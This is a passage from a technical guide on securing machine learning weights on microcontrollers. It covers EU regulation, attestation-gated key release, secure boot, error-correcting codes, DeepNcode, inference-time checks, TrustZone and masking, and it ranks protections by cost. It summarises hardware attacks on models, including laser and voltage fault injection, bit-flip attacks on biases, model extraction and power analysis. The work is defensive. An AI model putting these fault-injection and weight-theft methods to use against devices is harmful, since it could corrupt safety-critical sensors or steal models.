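- **A connected product that is also high-risk AI** can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and showing this in its declaration of conformity. The maker's risk assessment has to consider attempts to change the system's behaviour, including adversarial inputs.
- **A medical device**, such as an insulin pump that uses a model to set the dose, can't take this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes it. If the model is high-risk, Article 15 applies directly, alongside the security rules in medical device law. The Commission may limit AI Act requirements where that law already gives equivalent protection.
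- **A machine**, such as the saw with its guard, no longer falls directly under Article 15. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. If the saw has a data connection, the Cyber Resilience Act covers it as well.

A grace period could delay the effect for years. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Manufacturers often sell the same industrial equipment for a long time, so some new machines could contain machine learning models that never had to meet these rules.

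Makers also have little official guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so makers can't yet follow an official EU standard for Article 15's security requirements.

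### Standards that name weights

The voluntary documents are more direct. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. They call for proportionate protection of model weights that could be confidential, which fits the argument that not every model needs secrecy. Developers should also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check the components for alterations.

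NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning covers model extraction, but its purpose is to classify attacks and defences. NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI recommends protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification, but it was written with large models in mind.

| Document | Status | What it requires or recommends | Names weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
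| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Confidentiality and integrity of stored data | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI | Resistance to alteration and, where appropriate, confidentiality attacks | No |
| ETSI's baseline requirements | Voluntary | Proportionate protection of confidential weights | Yes |
| NIST's generative AI guide | Voluntary | Protection of weights from access and modification | Yes |

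The binding rules therefore leave the manufacturer to decide whether its weights need secrecy.

### How larger machines protect weights

Companies that run valuable models on a customer's own servers face much the same problem as a doorbell maker, because the customer controls the hardware. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends withholding weights and keys from a machine until it passes attestation and provenance checks. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of what software it is running, and provenance is evidence of where the model came from and how it was built. A machine needs to pass both checks because a trustworthy computer can load a corrupted model, and a compromised computer can run a genuine one.

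Microsoft also distinguishes theft of stored files from theft while the model is running, when a compromised program may hold the decrypted weights. A machine can change after it passes the checks, so Microsoft treats permission to use the weights as a lease that the machine must renew with fresh evidence.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the security company OPAQUE, puts this idea into practice. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a server obtains the key to an encrypted model:

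1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running program and to a key for secure delivery. The graphics card does the same if the model's builder requires it.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and confirms that the evidence is recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates.
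4. If everything matches the builder's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card and on AMD and Intel servers. The version the public can try runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but don't verify any real hardware. The specification is still a developer preview.

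As with microcontrollers, an attacker who has extracted a signing key from the hardware can forge evidence that the broker can't distinguish from the real thing. Attackers can also bypass the protected memory that such systems depend on, as the DDRop attack on Intel and AMD servers showed in the same month.

Little of this system would fit in a cheap sensor. Unlike a typical microcontroller, these servers encrypt the memory that holds a running model. They also need a connection to the broker, while many sensors have to start and work offline. Microsoft accepts that disconnected machines can't depend on live revocation and suggests postponing risky operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. A saw guard can't postpone detecting a hand while the saw is running, but it can keep the saw from starting.

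The economics are different too. A company that licenses a large model to a few dozen customers can run a key broker and negotiate conditions with each of them. A sensor maker that sells 200,000 units to people it never meets would have to keep the broker online for as long as they use the product.

Microsoft's advice on limiting what a model can do is easier to apply here. It recommends treating a model's output as a proposed action and using a separate program with fixed rules to allow or block it. Actions with serious consequences need independent approval, an interlock or a safe way to fail. On the saw, the interlock could be a simple light barrier that stops the blade whenever something crosses it, even if an attacker has corrupted every weight in the model.

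## Which protections fit on a microcontroller, and what do they cost?

Many microcontrollers already let a maker lock the debug port, block changes to flash and check signatures. These protections stop the easiest attacks and don't slow the model down. Protections against faults and power measurements take more memory or time, and very few have been tested against real attacks on a chip.

For scale, the CIFAR-10 classifier has 89,440 bytes of weights and takes 99.1 ms per picture on a Cortex-M7. Researchers usually report the time a protection takes rather than the energy it uses. When a processor draws steady power, energy use is proportional to time, so a protection that doubles the computing time roughly doubles the energy per picture.

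### Stopping lasting changes

Secure boot checks the software's signature before the software starts:

1. The maker computes a hash of the software image and signs it with a private key.
2. The factory burns the matching public key into the chip, where nobody can change it.
3. At every start, a small boot program hashes the image again and checks the result against the signature. It runs the software only if they match.

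The signature check also protects the weights if they are part of the signed image. If the weights are in a separate flash chip, the maker has to include that chip's contents in the signed data. A device can run the same check before it installs an update. It should also refuse older versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

Huckelberry and colleagues describe several useful settings on STMicroelectronics chips. Write protection stops anyone from writing or erasing chosen regions of flash. Readout protection, at its highest level, blocks debug-port access to flash and SRAM but still allows updates. A maker who plans to update the model can't write-protect it permanently but can lock the boot program. Execute-only memory is less useful here because the processor can fetch instructions from it but can't load data, and the inference loop loads weights as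 data.

A voltage glitch made the RP2350 run unsigned code without any key, so it is too optimistic to conclude, as the survey does, that an attacker would need the maker's keys to get past secure boot and write protection.

Boot programs can make such glitches harder to exploit. *Software Security*, by the security company eShard, explains the four levels of hardening in MCUboot, an open-source boot program for microcontrollers. With hardening off, the code for a successful check is 0, a value that a fault can easily produce. At the next level, the code is a 32-bit number with 15 ones in a fixed pattern. If the program detects a fault, it enters an endless loop made of several loop instructions, so an attacker can't escape by skipping one of them.

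Arm's *TF M fault injection mitigation* (2020) discusses countermeasures for Trusted Firmware-M, security software for Cortex-M chips. Their stated aim is to keep unauthenticated code from running. They protect the start-up, before the neural network runs.

### Why a hash misses a transient fault

Suppose a laser sets the sign bit of a stored 77 while the chip is reading it.

| Moment | Value in flash | Value the processor receives | Result of the hash check |
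|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 77 | 77 | Match |
| Inference, during the pulse | 77 | −51 | No check takes place |
| Another check afterwards | 77 | 77 | Match |

Checking the hash more often doesn't help, because the stored weight never changes. The hash would catch the fault only if the pulse hit while the chip was computing the hash.

A start-up check can also miss a lasting error if the device hashes the weights in flash before copying them into RAM and a fault occurs during the copy. Hashing the copy in RAM instead catches the error and adds no overhead.

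*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reviews two methods that repeat the check while the model is in use. RADAR keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. On ResNet-18, it detects 96.1% of attacks, takes 5.6 KB of memory and adds less than 1% to the computation. HASHTAG compares hashes. In its developers' tests on the same network, it detects every attack, takes 1.8 KB of memory and adds 0.01% to the computation. Both methods suit weights in RAM, where an altered bit stays altered, but for weights in flash they would mostly reread intact data.

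### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code can check each value as it is read from memory. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or one extra byte for every eight weights. This increases the memory needed for the weights by 12.5%, which is 11,180 bytes for the CIFAR-10 classifier. On chips with error correction built into the flash, the check bits have their own cells, so the developer doesn't lose any of the advertised memory.

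Seven of the eight check bits each record whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit is wrong, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. Seven checks have 128 possible results, enough for a different result for each of the 71 bits involved and one for no error. The eighth check bit covers the whole block and distinguishes one error from two. The memory can therefore correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. Huckelberry and colleagues report the same for STMicroelectronics' chips.

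If the correction happens after the sensing circuit, it should repair the single-bit laser faults from the earlier experiments. It misses other faults:

- Three wrong bits in a block can look like one, in which case the circuit "repairs" a bit that was correct.
- The code can't see a value that changes after the check, on its way to the processor or inside it.
- When a pulse skips an instruction, as in the tests by Gaine and colleagues, every weight is still correct.
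- If someone rewrites the flash in the normal way, the chip computes new check bits that fit the altered weights.

A strong electromagnetic pulse on the memory itself would cause more errors than the circuit could correct, but the circuit would probably detect them. In tests on a separate memory chip, pulses changed up to 7.5% of the bits. If those errors fell at random, about 91% of the 72-bit blocks would contain three or more, which the circuit couldn't repair. But the model has 11,180 blocks, so some would almost certainly trigger an alarm.

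An alarm can help someone who wants to steal the weights. If the chip resets whenever it finds a wrong bit, a safe-error attacker can watch for resets instead of changes in the model's scores. Silently correcting single errors avoids this, but an attacker with two laser beams could force two bits at once, and a reset would then show that both were 0. A maker who wants to keep the weights secret should have the chip count its alarms and stop working after a few, while still tolerating the occasional accidental error.

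### DeepNcode

Velčický and colleagues' method replaces each weight with a longer code word. In ordinary 4-bit storage, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111, so flipping the sign bit turns one into the other. In their 7-bit code, −1 is 1000110 and 7 is 0111001, so an attacker has to flip all seven bits to make the same change. The team chose code words that differ in as many bits as possible for weights that ordinarily differ only in the sign bit, because 80% of the weight changes in their simulated attacks on 8-bit networks altered that bit.

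An 8-bit weight needs at least 12 bits in this scheme. The next table compares the cost with that of an ordinary code.

| Code | Extra memory for 89,440 weights | Errors it always detects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 check bits per 64 | 11,180 bytes (12.5%) | Two in any group of eight weights |
| DeepNcode, 12 bits per weight | 44,720 bytes (50%) | Two in every weight |
| DeepNcode, 13 bits per weight | 55,900 bytes (62.5%) | Three in every weight |
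| DeepNcode, 14 bits per weight | 67,080 bytes (75%) | Three in every weight |

With the 12-bit code, the average number of flips needed to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20 rose from 19 to 223. The team calculated this without injecting any faults, by taking the weight changes that attacks had made in the unprotected network and counting how many flips the same changes would take in the new code. An attacker who knows the code could look for changes that need fewer flips, and the code guarantees only that turning one valid weight into another takes at least three. The code therefore multiplies the flips an attacker needs by somewhere between three and twelve, probably nearer twelve for attacks that rely on sign bits.

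DeepNcode also suits a computer better than a microcontroller. On a desktop PC, decoding the weights took 37% as long as an inference. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1,000 inferences, since a Rowhammer attack on the protected model would take at least 11 seconds, but a laser attack needs only one read. A small chip may also lack the 87.3 KiB of free SRAM needed to keep a decoded copy of the classifier, and would then have to decode each weight every time it reads it.

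The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the decoding program because it is stored in flash, which the team considers safe from Rowhammer and most other faults. But the laser experiments disturbed reads from flash, where microcontrollers usually store both the program and the weights.

### Checks during inference

A range check tests for results too large to be genuine. The developer records the smallest and largest outputs of each layer on sample data, and the device raises an alarm or clips any later output that falls well outside those limits. This works for floating-point models, where one flipped bit can produce an enormous number.

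Restricting the range of activations does little to protect 8-bit models. Abumandour and colleagues tested one version, Ranger, against their attack on biases and other high-precision values, and the attack succeeded as often as before on all six image and speech networks. An 8-bit model already cuts off each output at the limits of its range, and Ranger's limits were the same in 91% of the activation layers. A corrupted bias holds a filter's output at the limit, which passes the check. Setting separate limits for every channel worked slightly better, lowering the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on the other five networks.

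Aegis adds small classifiers throughout the network and picks at random which one gives the answer, so a fault in a late layer affects only some answers. Against the same attack, it raised the median number of flips needed to ruin ResNet18 from four to six. Most of the targeted values were in the first layers, which feed nearly every classifier. Even after the team trained the extra classifiers on their own bit flips, 99% of attacks succeeded, with a median of ten flips. Aegis would also be hard to fit on a microcontroller, since Velčický and colleagues report that the extra memory it needs for small networks is more than three times the original size.

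Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, use mathematical identities to check activation functions. The sigmoid function, for example, is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

so 1/y − 1 must equal e^(−x). The program calculates both sides separately and reports an error if they differ by more than a small tolerance. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it repeats the calculation on an encoded input. The checks added less than 1% to the clock cycles on an ATmega328P microcontroller and caught nearly all the faults in a simulation. They don't notice a wrong weight, because the activation function then correctly processes a wrong total.

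A similar check can cover weights. If a layer's outputs are yⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ, then

Σⱼ yⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ + Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ

where sᵢ is the sum of all the weights that multiply input xᵢ. The developer calculates these sums in advance. Suppose an input of 2 has weights of 3 and 5, which contribute 6 and 10 to two outputs. The total is 16, the same as 8 × 2. If a fault turns the 5 into −123, the total becomes −240 and no longer matches.

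For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this check would need about 5.4 kB to store the sums and about 3% more arithmetic, because each layer in effect gets one extra filter. The check is exact with integers, so it needs no tolerance, and it also covers the biases. It has to use the 32-bit totals, before the chip reduces them to 8 bits. These figures are calculated, and real code could be slower because the check interrupts a tightly optimised loop.

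Some measures with less overhead help against attacks that end a loop early. The program can count the filters it has computed and stop if there are fewer than 32. It can also clear the layer's part of SRAM before each inference, so that a shortened loop can't repeat the previous person's answer.

### Guarding the biases first

Most published defences protect only the weights. Abumandour and colleagues point out that RADAR, HASHTAG and a decoy method called NeuroPots all monitor the bits that a gradient search would choose. One error-correcting scheme made for neural networks leaves out the 32-bit biases, but error correction for the whole flash covers them.

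Protecting biases takes little memory because there are few of them. The CIFAR-10 classifier's biases would take up 552 bytes. Storing two more copies would take 1,104 bytes, or 1.2% of the weights' size, and the program could use whichever value at least two copies agree on. An attacker would then have to corrupt two copies in the same way. Biases make up a larger share of DS-CNN, the speech model, and the extra copies would take about 4.7 kB.

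The scale factors should get the same protection. Abumandour and colleagues cite an experiment by Gongye and Fei on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, in which flipping one bit of a scale factor could make a quantized network fail. NNoM's 8-bit biases are already less exposed.

### Doing the work twice

A device can run the model twice and compare the results, which would take about 198 ms per picture instead of 99. Three runs with a majority vote would take about 297 ms, but the device could continue after a single fault. Ahmadi and colleagues note that aircraft often use three copies of the hardware, while Tesla's driving computers use two. An extra tenth of a second may be acceptable for a sensor that wakes once a minute, but a device that listens continuously may not have the time.

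Running inference twice and comparing the results catches a transient fault in one of the runs, but not an altered weight in flash, because both runs then give the same wrong answer.

It also assumes that the attacker can't repeat the fault. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* presents a tool that injects several coordinated voltage faults, and points out that most protections guard against only one. Needing a second fault still makes the attack harder. If each pulse succeeds 13% of the time and the faults are independent, both would work in 1.7% of attempts, and the attacker would need about 41 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of five with a single fault. In 23% of attempts, only one fault would work and the comparison would fail, causing about 13 alarms for every success. A device that locks itself after three alarms would therefore usually stop the attack.

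Randomness makes it harder to produce the same wrong result twice. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) proposes replacing a calculation with several randomised versions whose results combine into the correct answer. For a layer with weights W and input x, the program can use

Wx = W(x + r) − Wr

with a new random r each time. This also makes the chip's power use harder to interpret. *Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms*, a 2026 paper from the HOST conference on hardware security, builds on this idea, and there are now versions for convolutions, matrix multiplication and the sigmoid function.

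The paper on the fault-triggered backdoor tested a simple form of protection on a real chip. The program copied each pixel using x = (x + r) − r, did this twice with different random numbers, compared the results, and then read the stored value back. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none produced an undetected fault, so the true success rate of an attack is probably below 0.6%. That estimate applies only to a single fault at one chosen moment during copying. Two faults with the same effect could still get through, and the test didn't cover the convolutions, which take most of the running time.

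### Sensors

Some chips have circuits that monitor the supply voltage or clock and reset the chip if either looks abnormal. These circuits take no processor time, and the chip's price includes them. Light sensors can detect an opened package, but manufacturers use them mainly in chips built for security.

*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* notes that each type of sensor covers only its own type of fault. A voltage detector may not detect a laser, for example. The RP2350's four glitch detectors also missed faults of the kind they were meant to catch, so a sensor is better as an addition to software checks than as a replacement. *Michscan* (2025) instead uses power measurements to check whether a running network is still intact.

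### Encrypting the weights

Encryption protects weights in an update file or an external flash chip if the key is stored somewhere safer, such as protected memory inside the microcontroller. The microcontroller has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Decrypting the whole CIFAR-10 classifier at start-up would take 87.3 KiB of SRAM. Decrypting one layer at a time would take 50 KiB, the size of the largest layer, but the microcontroller would have to decrypt the layers again for every picture.

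Encryption hardware makes memory encryption more practical for TinyML than Huckelberry and colleagues suggest, as measurements on one chip with such hardware show. They think encryption would probably add too much overhead, because the device would be encrypting and decrypting constantly. That is a fair judgement of a chip that does it all in software.

### TrustZone

*IP Protection in TinyML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines encryption with TrustZone, which divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world. The hardware checks each memory access and stops code in the normal world from reading secure regions. If the model runs in the secure world, an attacker who takes over the Bluetooth software in the normal world still can't read the weights.

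The STML protection system ran on an STM32L5 board with a Cortex-M33 processor, 512 KiB of flash and 256 KiB of SRAM. The seven test models took up 145 to 420 KB of flash and included speech, picture and anomaly detectors. If a model fits entirely in the secure world, the protection adds 0.0026% to its running time on average. For a person detector that takes 257 ms, that would be about 7 microseconds.

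Protecting larger models adds more overhead. STML keeps the layers that don't fit in memory encrypted on an external card and decrypts them when the model needs them. It also moves data out of SRAM when the chip switches between worlds. With memory split evenly between the worlds, the overhead averaged 15%. STML then reduced this overhead by 40%, which would leave about 9%, by dividing memory more cleverly, loading one layer while computing another, and redesigning the models to need less computation. The redesign would also speed up an unprotected model, so not all of the 40% comes from more efficient protection.

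TrustZone controls which software can access the secure world's flash and SRAM, but it doesn't encrypt their contents. Someone who probes the memory or its connections can bypass it. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, so STML protects against hostile software but not against attacks that use a laser or a power probe.

Many chips lack TrustZone. Huckelberry and colleagues list the Cortex-M0 and M0+ as examples, and the Cortex-M3, M4 and M7 chips used in most of the experiments described earlier don't have it either.

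### Memory protection without TrustZone

A simpler circuit can also separate the model from the rest of the program. *Model theft attack against a tinyML application* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) demonstrates an attack on a system that had no memory protection and ran all code with full privileges. The system was a handwritten-digit recogniser running on X-HEEP, an open-source microcontroller design based on RISC-V, a free alternative to Arm's instruction set. The researchers deliberately left a flaw in the program that receives commands, which let them run their own code by sending an overlong command. Their code sent the entire data memory, including the model, out through the serial port.

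Two optional RISC-V features could have prevented this: a user mode with fewer privileges, and physical memory protection, which sets read, write and execute permissions for each memory region. Porsia and colleagues recommend running the neural network in the privileged mode and the command program in user mode, and making the model readable only from the privileged mode. The chip could also block execution from the data region, so the attacker's code would never start. The researchers couldn't test either fix because X-HEEP's processors had neither feature.

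Many Cortex-M chips have a similar circuit, the memory protection unit, which nearly all the software images in Tan and colleagues' sample left unused. Using it on these chips requires no extra hardware, so the main expense is the engineering work to divide a program that was written as a single piece.

### Hiding the weights from a power probe

Masking splits a secret value into random parts. Instead of multiplying an input x by a weight w, the chip calculates

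(w + r)x − rx = wx

with a new random r each time. Neither w + r nor r reveals the weight on its own, so the power use of each multiplication no longer follows a fixed secret. The multiplications take twice as long. The harder step comes afterwards, when the layer replaces negative results with zero. The chip needs to know the sign of the total, but recombining the parts would expose the value that the masking was meant to hide.

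This helps explain why masking can take so much more time and memory. Huckelberry and colleagues cite worst cases in which it needs more than seven times the processor cycles and eleven times the RAM. At those rates, the CIFAR-10 classifier would take about 0.7 seconds per picture, and its working memory would grow from 133 KB to almost 1.5 MB, more than any of the boards compared earlier has. Even for AES encryption, a much smaller task, basic masking doubles the computing time or needs more than 64 KB for tables.

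Kurian and colleagues found a way to make power measurements less revealing, with less overhead. They trained several interchangeable versions of each layer and chose one version per layer at random for each inference. Two versions of each of four layers give 16 possible networks. On Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, this brought the measured leakage below the usual detection threshold for most of a network and changed the accuracy by less than 1%.

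The accelerator can't skip the versions it doesn't need, so size and running time grow with the number of versions. A microcontroller could run only the selected version. Two versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier would take 175 KiB of flash but add hardly any running time. Nobody appears to have measured this on a microcontroller, and an attacker who collects more traces might still separate the versions. The random scaling that disrupts the safe-error attack needs even less memory, but its inventors tested it against faults, not power analysis.

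### What has faced a real attack?

Measuring the cost of a protection is much easier than testing whether it works, and most papers do more of the first.

| Protection | Where researchers measured the cost | How they tested the protection |
|---|---|---|
| RP2350 boot checks and glitch detectors | Part of a commercial chip | Real faults, several of which got through |
| Randomised copying | No cost figures | 500 real pulses, none of which got through |
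| MAED | ATmega328P and an FPGA | Simulated faults |
| DeepNcode | Desktop PC | Calculation based on simulated attacks |
| Range restriction and Aegis | Not for microcontrollers | Simulated bit flips, which got through |
| STML | Cortex-M33 | No physical attacks |
| RISC-V memory protection | No cost figures | A real attack on a chip design without it |
| Several versions of each layer | Google Edge TPU | Real side-channel measurements |

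The RP2350's defences look weak in this table partly because people tried hard to break them. A method that hasn't been attacked in this way may have worse flaws, so "nearly 100% detection" in a simulation shouldn't count for more than a contest where people found specific weaknesses that led to fixes.

### What to buy first

The table matches each attack with the protection that gives the most for its cost.

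| Attack | Protection | Cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged update | Signature and version check | Time at installation only | An attacker with the signing key |
| Rewriting through the debug port | Closed port, write protection, secure boot | No inference time | Some glitches at start-up |
| Reading internal flash | Readout protection | A chip setting | Attacks on flawed versions |
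| Reading external flash | Encryption | Decryption time and SRAM | Power analysis |
| Flaw in other software | Memory protection unit or TrustZone | 0.0026% to 15% more time with TrustZone | Physical attacks |
| One wrong bit on reading | Error-correcting code | 12.5% more memory | Three or more errors, skipped instructions |
| Corrupted bias | Three copies | 1,104 bytes for the classifier | Matching faults in two copies |
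| Skipped instructions | Loop counts, sum checks or a second run | From a few instructions to double the time | Several coordinated faults |
| Safe-error attack | Random scaling | Very little time | An attacker who averages many runs |
| Power analysis | Several versions of each layer, or masking | Twice the flash, or up to 7 times the cycles and 11 times the RAM | An attacker with enough traces |
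| Copying the model's answers | None of the above | | |

A maker with little to spend could go through them in this order:

1. Close the debug port and turn on readout protection before the product leaves the factory.
2. Turn on secure boot and signed updates, and make sure the signature covers the model. Use the boot program's fault hardening if it has any.
3. Use the memory protection unit to keep radio and command software away from the weights.
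4. Keep three copies of the biases and scale factors, count loop passes and clear old results. Together these should cost the classifier a few kilobytes at most.
5. If strangers can reach the device and a wrong answer could hurt someone, choose a chip with error correction and glitch detectors, and add sum checks or a second run. A physical interlock like the saw's light barrier should come before any of these.
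6. Pay for encryption and side-channel protection only if the weights are worth stealing. A model in external flash is the exception, since copying it is so easy that even a moderately valuable one should be encrypted.
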